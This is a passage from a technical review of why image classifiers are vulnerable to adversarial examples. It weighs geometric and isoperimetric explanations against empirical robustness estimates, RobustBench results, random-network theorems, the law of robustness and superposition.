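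The exact rates are not reliable. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. A 96 by 96 pixel colour image has 27,648 dimensions, and each class contained only a few hundred to a few thousand images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this procedure as a numerical device that doesn't attempt to sample the true class faithfully. The 500 photographs of a dish can vary in at most 499 directions, so the width of the box in all other directions depends on these alterations.

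The true class could be larger than the box, because new photographs of pizza might fall outside it, or much smaller, because the photographs might fill only a tiny part of it. But the conclusion about the theorem does not depend on precise rates. For the theorem to guarantee anything about a mean squared change of 0.0001 at 64 by 64 pixels, λ would have to be below about 0.0005, which means a cube with sides longer than 0.9995.

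### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to test whether real image classes are separated in the sense that Pal's group requires. Measuring the distances between images in existing collections is much easier. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used l-infinity distance to find the closest pairs of images with different labels. In CIFAR-10, the closest such training images were 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. For photographs of house numbers, the figure was 0.094, three times the limit, after they set aside three duplicate or very noisy images.

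*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest l2 distance of 3.61 between differently labelled images among 10,000 from CIFAR-10. For Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, the smallest distance is 5.24.

Yang and colleagues prove that if whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to r. They acknowledge that they measured only samples. This is a serious limitation because samples in high dimensions are nearly always far apart. If you draw 10,000 random noise images from the cube and label each by whether its average brightness is above mid-grey, the closest two images with different labels will be more than 20 apart. This sample looks better separated than CIFAR-10, yet almost all its images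 are within 1 of the boundary.

The distances show that the collections contain few near-duplicates with conflicting labels, but not what labels the images in between should have. The main evidence that whole classes are separated is still that people rarely label a photograph differently after a small change to it.

A certificate of robustness is more informative than a distance between samples because it proves that a classifier gives the same answer at every point within a certain distance of a given image. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that Pal's conditions do not include a way to find the sets in which real classes lie. The paper uses an already trained network to turn each image into a list of features. If the features of each class roughly follow a bell-curve distribution,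 the conditions for robustness become formulas that researchers can check. The paper's classifier matched or exceeded earlier methods in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so at least some robustness is possible on real photographs.

### Attacks become easier at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that larger images were harder to protect in trained networks, although the increase in localization with resolution might suggest the opposite. They tested 192 networks, covering every combination of four network designs, four image sizes, three image collections and four defence settings: no defence, training on adversarial examples, compressing the input as a JPEG file, or removing noise from it.

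They searched for the smallest change that would fool each network on each image it had classified correctly. The next table shows, for the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change (in millionths) that was enough to fool it on 90 per cent of those images.

| Collection | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Reduction from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 15-fold |
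| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 23-fold |

The same trend appeared at other success rates and when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class. The reduction was greatest for ResynthDB, perhaps because a classifier has only weak cues for telling which generator made an image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks.

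The result partly depends on how one measures the size of the change. The mean squared change averages over all the values in an image, and a 400 by 400 pixel image has 39 times as many as a 64 by 64 one. The l2 length of the change rose, from 2.0 to 5.2 for Food-30, from 2.9 to 4.6 for VegSeed and from 0.9 to 1.2 for ResynthDB. If images covered the cube evenly, the cube theorem's distance would stay the same as n grew, and the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. For digits enlarged with identical blocks, the limit on the mean squared change would not fall. The measured reductions in mean squared change lie between these two cases.

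The proof about enlarged digits suggests that the reduction is avoidable. A classifier of large photographs could first shrink them to 64 by 64 pixels by averaging and then pass them to a network trained on photographs shrunk in the same way. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier would take at least as large a mean squared change as fooling the small network alone. The classifier would have only the small network's accuracy on unaltered images, which was typically lower than that of large-image networks. At that level of accuracy, large-image networks need not be more fragile. A defender of the geometric reply would have to show that the extra accuracy requires the extra fragility.

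### Images that get no label

People would give no label to most images in the cube. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, show that such theorems can still apply to human labelling. They imagine a person who sees an image and picks one label or none, while a computer ensures that the same image always gets the same answer. If at least half of all possible images get no label, the cube theorem applies to all the labelled images as a single class, because together they fill at most half of the space.

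Dai and Gifford's result covers every classifier of digital images and makes no assumption about where natural images lie. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, it implies that changing about 630 of the 150,528 values is enough to move more than 99 per cent of the images out of any class that contains at most half of all possible images. So if every labelled image counts equally, changing a few hundred values in nearly any of them can produce an image that people could not label. Dai and Gifford note that such small changes can still be clearly visible.

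This is compatible with stable human vision because the result counts all possible images equally. A cat photograph remains recognisable under a good deal of noise, and it has vastly more noisy versions than nearly clean ones. Almost every image that people would label "cat" is therefore so noisy that the cat is barely recognisable, which is why changing a few hundred more values can make the image unreadable. An ordinary photograph need not be as close to losing its label.

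The theorem therefore applies to typical labelled images even if the person or network labelling them can answer "don't know". Human labels can still be stable on photographs because photographs are very untypical of the images people can recognise.

### The choice of distance

At the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255, the cube theorem's simplest formula guarantees nothing, even if U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues give a sharper version that accounts for how little of the cube a label covers. If there are 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, and each is spread evenly over a different thousandth of the cube, this version guarantees that about 24 per cent of a class's images are mislabelled or within 8/255 of a different label.

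This falls far short of the claim that nearly every image is vulnerable. The geometric reply therefore has the least support for one of the most studied attacks. A network may still fail on almost all images under this limit, but the theorem does not explain why.

### Thickening the data with noise

If photographs vary in fewer directions than there are pixel values, they fill no volume and U is infinite. To keep the argument relevant, Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a small random amount to each pixel value, so that every photograph becomes a small cube of noisy copies and the class as a whole has some volume. An attacker would then look for adversarial examples near the noisy copies.

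We can test this by adding noise of up to 8/255 in either direction to each value of a CIFAR-10 image. The noisy copies of one photograph fill a small cube with sides of 16/255 and a volume of about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴. If a class had 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely photographs whose small cubes didn't overlap, U would still be about 10³⁵⁹⁴. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for distances below about 51, which is close to the longest diagonal of the cube of all possible images, 55.4. To bring U down to 145, the class would need about 10³⁶⁹² such photographs. Stronger noise would lower U, but noise strong enough to spread a few photographs over most of the cube of possible images would also make them unrecognisable.

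The defender can instead apply the theorem inside the small cube around a single photograph, where the noisy copies are spread evenly. When this cube is stretched to full size, at least 99 per cent of the noisy copies lie within 0.12 of a mistake if the classifier gets 1 per cent of them wrong.

But like the result by Ford's group on noisy photographs, this theorem requires the classifier to mislabel some noisy copies of the photograph. If people recognise the cat in every noisy copy, a classifier with human concepts does too, and the theorem sets no upper limit on the distance from the photograph to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently.

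## How close trained models come to the estimated limits

Photographs fill too little of the cube for the volume-based theorems to guarantee anything about them. The theorems for classifiers that make errors could still apply, because they depend only on how quickly an error region takes in more of the data as it expands. Researchers have estimated this rate from real image datasets and used it to estimate the best robustness possible for any classifier with a given error rate. Trained networks are much less robust than this estimated limit.

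### Finding the error region that grows least

If a classifier's error rate is m, the best it can do is to make its errors in the region that gains the fewest images when it expands by ε:

h(m, ε) = the smallest possible value of μ(E_ε), over all sets E with μ(E) ≥ m.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "intrinsic robustness" for 1 − h(m, ε), the largest share of images that can be safe from changes of size ε if the classifier's error rate is at least m.

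Nobody knows the distribution μ for photographs, so the researchers used a sample of images in its place. Sampled photographs are far apart, so a set that consists of only 5 per cent of them reaches no other sampled image when it expands slightly. The set seems not to grow, but new photographs would almost never fall in it. To avoid this problem, the researchers searched only among simple shapes and measured the result on held-out images.

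For l-infinity changes, the error region is everything outside a number of boxes:

1. Rank the images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded regions come first.
2. Take the most crowded share q, sort these images into T clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region.
4. Adjust q to find the region that gains the fewest images when it expands by ε, while still containing at least a share m of them.

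The imagined classifier misclassifies only unusual images. On CIFAR-10, the best such error region contained 5.9 per cent of the held-out images, and 18.1 per cent when expanded by 8/255. A classifier with a 5.9 per cent error rate could therefore be robust to changes of that size on about 82 per cent of images.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also matched the error rate to that of networks that Aleksander Madry's group had trained on adversarial examples. For MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, attacks on the network succeeded for 10.7 per cent of images and the estimated minimum was 8.3 per cent, so the network seemed close to the limit. For CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded for 53.0 per cent of images and the estimated minimum was 29.2 per cent.

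For l2 changes, the error region was a union of balls centred on training images, added one at a time. A region containing 5.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images grew to contain only 6.6 per cent when expanded by 0.98. If images were spread evenly over the cube, the same expansion would increase any region of that size to at least 79 per cent. So CIFAR-10 images do not concentrate the way points spread evenly over the cube do.

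### A tighter estimate from half-spaces

A search may miss the best region, so apart from sampling error, these estimates can only underestimate the best possible robustness. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true value as the number of boxes and images grows, if there are at least T⁴ images for T boxes. They used 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, which would require 2.56 million images, but the dataset has 60,000.

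*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched among half-spaces instead. A half-space is the set of images x whose weighted sum of pixel values, w·x, is below some threshold. An attacker who can change every value by ε can lower this sum by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. The attacker can therefore move few images into the half-space if the weighted sum varies widely between images and Σ|wᵢ| is small.

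The algorithm starts from the directions in which the images vary most. It raises each direction's weights to various powers, which can shift most of the weight onto a few pixel values. It then sets the threshold so that the half-space contains a share m of the images, and keeps the half-space that gains the fewest images.

They tested both methods on artificial data for which the answer is known, 784 independent bell-curve coordinates. With an error rate of 5 per cent and changes of one standard deviation, the true minimum is 25.95 per cent. The half-space search gave 26.4 per cent and the box search 89.8 per cent. The box search also did much worse on real images:

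| Collection | Error rate | Size of change | Minimum share vulnerable, boxes | Minimum share vulnerable, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | about 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5–6% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5–6% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The MNIST network that seemed close to its limit was therefore not close at all.

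A better choice of region could raise the CIFAR-10 figure at 8/255 only slightly. The half-space contains 5.2 per cent of the images, and expanding a region cannot reduce the share it contains, so the best possible robustness for this error rate is between 93.7 and 94.8 per cent. The sampling error is also small, at roughly 0.14 percentage points, because Prescott and colleagues measured the chosen half-space on about 30,000 held-back images.

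A simple example shows how an error region can grow so little. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when one pixel value is very dark. A single pixel value in CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.25. If these values followed a bell curve, an error region covering the darkest 5 per cent of images would grow to only 6.4 per cent after a change of 8/255. But no learner would make its errors in this pattern. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that training may not be able to produce the classifier their estimate describes.

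### Where classifiers actually make errors

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that these estimates ignore the labels. In their example, each class is a bell-curve cluster, and the class boundary lies halfway between the two. The error region that grows least is a half-space at the far edge of one cluster, where every point and all its neighbours clearly belong to the same class. Real classifiers tend to make their errors near the class boundary.

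To find out where errors fall, they used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

If 90 per cent of people choose "cat", the official label, and the rest choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.2. If they split evenly, it is 1, and if everyone chooses "dog", it is 2. The average was below 0.1 for all test images and between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust networks misclassified.

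Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for the slowest-growing region but required an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For an error rate of 8 per cent and changes of 8/255, the estimated limit fell from 90 to 82 per cent. The best network at the time reached 66 per cent. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the limit fell only from 92.4 to 91.0 per cent.

They describe their figures as upper bounds on achievable robustness, but this holds only if the search found the best region. The search again used boxes, with 5,000 images for searching and 5,000 for testing, so the true limit may be higher. The steep fall between error rates of 5 and 8 per cent may be partly due to the search having few uncertain images left to find. The threshold of 0.17 also comes from the errors existing networks make. A future classifier could make different errors, so this limit is not a consequence of geometry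 alone.

Zhang and Evans suggest that uncertain images, those whose labels people disagree on, may explain the vulnerability of robust networks better than concentration does, but their data limit how much such images can explain. More than 80 per cent of the test images have an uncertainty below 0.1. One of the robust networks failed under attack on 40.5 per cent of the images, so at least half of its failures were on images that people label with little disagreement. Letting this network skip the most uncertain 2 per cent of images raised its robust accuracy only from 59.5 to 60.4 per cent.

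### Limits for a classifier without errors

All these estimates assume that the classifier makes some errors on unaltered images. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives a limit without this assumption. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a horse are at most 2ε apart. An attacker can turn either one into the image halfway between them by changing it by at most ε. A classifier gives this image only one label, so it must get either the cat or the horse wrong.

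The next step is to form as many such pairs as possible, using each photograph only once. If 200 of 2,000 cats can be paired with 200 of 2,000 horses, every classifier makes at least 200 errors on the 4,000 attacked images, or 5 per cent. Finding the largest set of pairs is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, for two classes, some classifier attains the minimum error this set implies.

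The calculation of the minimum error under attack used two classes from each of three image collections, with 2,000 training images per class. For l-infinity changes on CIFAR-10, the minimum was zero up to a size of about 0.2, more than six times the size of the usual attack. For MNIST, it was almost always zero until the size reached 0.5, at which point an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey. Geometry therefore did not prevent perfect robustness on these samples.

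For l2 changes, Bhagoji and colleagues found that trained networks had higher losses than the minimum possible, and that the gap widened as the changes grew. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples stopped working for changes longer than 1.5, although the two classes become impossible to tell apart only at much larger lengths.

The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between differently labelled images agree with these results. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, even the closest pairs in all four collections are more than twice the attack size apart, too far for an attacker to make them identical:

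| Collection | Usual attack size (l-infinity) | Closest pair within the training images | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Both checks cover only sampled images, so they can make robustness look easier to achieve than it is. The half-space estimate does not have this weakness, because a formula gives the distance from an image to a half-space regardless of which other images are in the sample.

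### The best robust accuracy so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks.

In April 2026, the highest reliable result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still 73.71 per cent, from a network published in 2024. A modified version of the same network reached 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack but only 73.10 per cent under an attack adapted to the modification. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best result was 42.66 per cent, from a network that classifies 75.22 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

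The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images each, attacking every image during training, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E.

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For artificial images as good as real ones, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent.

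They trained their best network on 300 million artificial images, using settings the formula recommended, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The predicted plateau therefore requires about a billion times more computation than any network they trained, and they studied only one family of networks. The results do show that gaining robustness merely by enlarging existing methods takes a very large amount of computation.

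### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the attacks themselves cause the plateau. Under attack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions of these images. The three people also classified the originals and did much better on them.

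An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, such as a different animal. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

If people correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues take the close match with the predicted plateau as support for both figures. But the plateau is a forecast for future networks facing attacks designed against them, whereas the people saw images designed to fool one existing network. An attack aimed at human vision might do more damage, so the human figure is probably too high. The trial was also very small, and the participants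 knew its purpose.

Still, the result fits the earlier experiments with robust guide networks, where changes averaging about 6 grey levels per value began to steer people's choices. An attack of 8/255 can change each value by up to 8 levels.

For about 3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, an attack of the usual size produced a picture that most people in the trial assigned to another class. The boundaries between human categories are therefore closer to some photographs than the distances between samples suggest, so perfect robust accuracy on this benchmark is probably impossible.

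The leaderboard uses the corrupted-instance definition, so on invalid images it counts a classifier's correct change of answer as an error. The concentration estimates use the error-region definition, which does not count such changes as errors. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49 per cent and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46 per cent.

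### The gap that geometry leaves

The 1,902 valid images are failures by any definition, because the network misclassifies them while people can still recognise the original class. So at least 19 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images are within 8/255 of a real error. For a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate, the half-space estimate is that about 6 per cent of images are unavoidably this close to an error. The network's error rate is 6.3 per cent, which should raise that share by only a point or two. More than a tenth of all test images are therefore close to errors that geometry does not explain.

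The network misclassifies 632 images without any attack, so at most 632 of these valid failures can be ordinary mistakes. The others, at least 1,270, are images it classified correctly until the attack changed them slightly.

With the label-uncertainty requirement, the unavoidable share is about 9 per cent for an error rate of 5 per cent and about 18 per cent for an error rate of 8 per cent. If the second figure is right, the network's 19 per cent is close to the best possible for a classifier that errs where present networks err. But this would not support the geometric reply, because it assumes the errors that the reply is supposed to explain.

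Better training has narrowed the gap between trained models and the estimated limits. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from about 47 per cent for the Madry group's network in 2018 to 66 per cent in 2021 and nearly 74 per cent in 2024, although the 2018 figure comes from weaker attacks. Excluding invalid images narrows the gap further. Better estimates of concentration have widened it by raising the limit for a 5 per cent error rate from about 82 to 94 per cent. The leaderboard shows no large advance between 2024 and April 2026.

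One possible explanation for the remaining gap is that robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of artificial tasks, each of which has a perfectly robust classifier. The sign of one coordinate of each input reveals the label, so a simple learner can reach perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs. The paper argues that learning a robust classifier nevertheless requires more data.

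Yang and colleagues found a similar difficulty in real networks. Networks trained for robustness did much better on their training images than on new ones, with or without an attack. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation, narrowed this gap and improved robust accuracy on new images for two of the training methods. If geometry alone had limited robust accuracy, changing the training method could not have raised it.

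## Vulnerability that comes from the network

Natural image classes appear to allow much more robust classifiers than anyone has trained, so much of the vulnerability must come from the networks or from how they learn. High-dimensional geometry could still be the cause, because a network combines thousands of input values using a very large number of weights.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the n pixel values with a threshold. If the weights have an average size of m and the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by

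ε · m · n.

They tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits, but 99 per cent after the attack changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. People can still read the altered digits, because nearly all the original pixels are either black or white. To people, the added pattern does not look related to 3s and 7s.

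Modern networks are not linear, but engineers build them from components that behave almost linearly because this makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack based on a linear approximation to work on them too. A one-step attack of this kind fooled a more complex network on 89.4 per cent of digits. Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks work better when they take many small steps and recalculate the direction after each one, which suggests that nonlinearity matters too.

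A large n is also not enough on its own. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss, and a typical pixel value is 0.5. Most of the contributions cancel, leaving a total of about 0.5 × √n. The attacker can reverse the total's sign by changing each pixel value by slightly more than 0.5/√n, or 2.3 grey levels for n = 3,072 and 0.3 for n = 150,528.

Now suppose every weight is +1, one class is brighter than the other by 0.2 at every pixel, and the threshold lies halfway between them. The attacker must change each pixel by 0.1, about 25 grey levels, however large n is. High dimension helps the attacker only if the pixel contributions in ordinary images largely cancel, and this depends on the weights.

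### Networks with random weights

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that networks with random weights, as they are before training, already have adversarial examples. Each network in the paper turns an input into a single number, and the sign of that number is the label.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a random linear function. Its gradient is the direction in which the output rises fastest. When the number of dimensions n is large, this random direction is almost at right angles to the input x, so the output at x is about 1/√n of what it would be if the two were aligned. Moving x along the gradient, or directly against it, therefore changes the output's sign after a distance of about 1/√n of the length of x, or 1.8 per cent for n = 3,072.

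The networks in the theorem consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A step could switch some of these units on or off, which would change the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large region around x, so the linear calculation remains nearly correct. For any given input, a single step along the gradient line is therefore very likely to change the label, and the step's length relative to the length of x is at most a constant times 1/√n.

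The constant grows with the number of layers, and the result assumes that no layer is exponentially wider than another. If the number of layers grows as a power of n, the network's output is almost the same for all inputs and adversarial examples are unlikely.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, extends such results to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Each position carries a list of d numbers. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for the rotations of d-dimensional space, and its simplest version has four steps:

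1. The random weights of the first layer follow a distribution that stays the same under rotation. The chance that an input has a nearby adversarial example is therefore the same as for a randomly rotated copy, in which every position's list undergoes the same rotation.
2. Suppose that reversing the sign of every input value reverses the sign of the output. If d is even, this reversal is itself a rotation. The output is then at least zero for at least half of the rotated copies, and at most zero for at least half.
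3. By the isoperimetric inequality, nearly all rotated copies lie close to both of these sets.
4. The original input therefore almost certainly lies close to an input with a different answer, unless its own output is exactly zero.

The necessary change is at most about a constant times the input's length divided by √d. This version allows any number of later layers, of any width. Another version covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers.

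The theorem has limited use for photographs. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so d = 3, and the bound exceeds the length of the image. The theorem becomes useful if the first layer processes the image in large separate blocks, so that each position has hundreds of numbers. Even for d = 3,072, a 99 per cent guarantee requires allowing changes of up to 23 per cent of the input's length.

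### What untrained networks can tell us

An untrained network has no concepts, human or alien. Its labels are arbitrary, so it has adversarial examples only under the prediction-change definition. Its fragility shows that a network can be vulnerable without having learned anything strange from data.

Trained networks are not clearly less fragile than a random linear function. For 256 by 256 pixel images with a typical value of 0.5, a random linear function has a 90 per cent chance of changing its label within a distance of about 0.8. The food classifier that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained failed within a distance of 0.64 on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. The standard CIFAR-10 networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested were much more fragile than the random function. A quarter of their labels changed within a distance of 0.02 per cent of an image's length,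 compared with about 0.6 per cent for the random function.

The random-network theorems do not show that a network with human concepts would be vulnerable. They cover nearly all random settings of the weights, but training searches for very unusual settings, and a network with human concepts would have to have one of these. The geometric reply works only if adversarial examples are just as probable given human concepts as given alien ones. The theorems show that adversarial examples are highly probable in networks with no concepts, but they do not establish how probable they are in networks with human concepts. Vulnerability can therefore still be evidence against human concepts, although it does not show what the network has instead.

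A defender could answer that a trained network keeps some of its initial randomness. Suppose its output is the sum of a score that follows the human concept and a small, nearly linear random remainder. The remainder would rarely matter for ordinary images, but a change aimed at it would affect the output about √n times as much as a random change of the same length. We might then describe the network as having the right concept plus some noise. We don't know whether trained networks work like this, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether they remain as close to linear as random ones.

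### The law of robustness

A network may also be fragile because it has too few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. Consider a network with p parameters and M training examples, each with n input values. Some of the labels contain noise that nobody could predict from the inputs. If the network fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, then with high probability L is at least roughly

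√(M · n / p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Distances here are on a scale where a typical input has a length of about 1.

A network with about M parameters can fit M labels, but its L is then about √n. Keeping L near 1 takes about M · n parameters, which is about 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

The proof uses isoperimetry to show that any given smooth function is unlikely to fit noisy labels. With labels of +1 and −1 chosen by coin toss, the argument runs as follows:

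1. Choose a function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, its output is close to its average for nearly all inputs, so it cannot often equal both +1 and −1. At least one of these values has a probability of at most about exp(−n/L²).
2. The chance that the function fits all M labels is therefore at most about exp(−Mn/L²).
3. Networks with p parameters can produce roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, again leaving out logarithmic factors. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about Mn/L².

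Isoperimetry helps only with fairly smooth functions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that once L exceeds about √n, isoperimetry gives no better bound than a standard inequality that holds for any data.

The isoperimetry assumption is also doubtful for photographs treated as a single group. Average brightness changes slowly between nearby images but differs greatly across a collection. Bubeck and Sellke allow mixtures of several groups that each satisfy isoperimetry, which is more realistic, but nobody has shown that photographs form such a mixture. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other distributions.

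Both of these laws assume a limit on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks with extremely large weights can violate their law. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks obey it up to a logarithmic factor, however large their weights.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with real networks but call the comparison highly speculative. They replace the number of pixels with a smaller "effective dimension", since images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST digits they take it to be between 15 and 150, which gives a requirement of about 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Madry's group, robust accuracy rose from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about 3 million.

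For ImageNet, they suggest that robust networks may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with the 100 million to 1 billion that robust networks had at the time. This forecast assumes that the images have an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite an estimate of only about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 600 million parameters, within the range of those networks. They note that the relevant dimension may be higher than such estimates, because a tightly packed set of images behaves as if it had more dimensions.

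Under the law, a network can be fragile even when the data permit robustness. Random training points are so far apart that we can build a robust function by placing a smooth bump around each one, with a height equal to its label. This takes about M · n parameters, which shows that the law is nearly exact. The construction works equally well with random labels, so fitting the training data robustly does not require any concept.

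For the same reason, the law applies to networks that memorise noise, not to a network that has learned only the right concept, which would not reproduce random errors in its training labels. For example, the rule for the two concentric spheres is perfectly accurate and robust, and it needs only one number, the threshold of 1.15. Bubeck and Sellke include the noise condition to exclude such cases, and they point out that a network could also avoid the law if training stopped before it fit the noise.

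### More features than dimensions

Networks may also be vulnerable because of how they store what they have learned. Researchers often describe the activity in a layer as a combination of features, such as "fur" or "wheel", each with its own direction in the space of possible activity. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles, but it has room for far more that are almost at right angles, because random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than the layer has dimensions.

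The disadvantage is interference, since activating one feature also slightly activates any others whose directions overlap with it. On ordinary inputs only a few features are active, so the effect is small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 1,000 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.02 raises "cat" by 1.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they stored more features per dimension, but leaves open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition, the storing of more features than a network has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

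Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They made the features rarer from one network to the next, which led the networks to store more of them. Vulnerability, which here means a larger reconstruction error rather than a wrong label, generally rose with superposition. It dipped once, when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

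Nobody has a direct way to measure or change superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity into separate features, on several versions of an image classifier. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately, which may mean that they have less superposition. In the last layer, adversarial images activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. Both results fit the proposal, but neither shows that superposition makes real classifiers vulnerable.

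Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the causal claim on an artificial task where they could calculate the correct label of every altered input. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. Attacks succeeded when it had fewer dimensions than classes, and they closely followed the direction predicted from the interference.

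Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers that compress the ten CIFAR-10 classes into a few dimensions before the final decision. With two dimensions, the pattern of interference predicted the side effects that successful attacks had on other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but has not been shown to be necessary.

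If superposition is the main cause, a network could learn largely the same features as humans and still answer differently from us on altered images because it stores those features too close together. The fault would lie in how it represents the features, not in which ones it has learned. A larger network, or one that represents fewer features, could in principle avoid this vulnerability.

### Measuring what a network accepts as a cat

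Salvatore and colleagues use high-dimensional geometry to argue for concept divergence. They measure the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is the set of images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9.

Each search starts from a new image of uniform random noise, keeps every value between 0 and 1, and stops as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9. From up to a million such searches, they estimate the dimension in two ways:

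- The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. It equals 1 if all the variation is along one direction and n if it is equal along all n directions.
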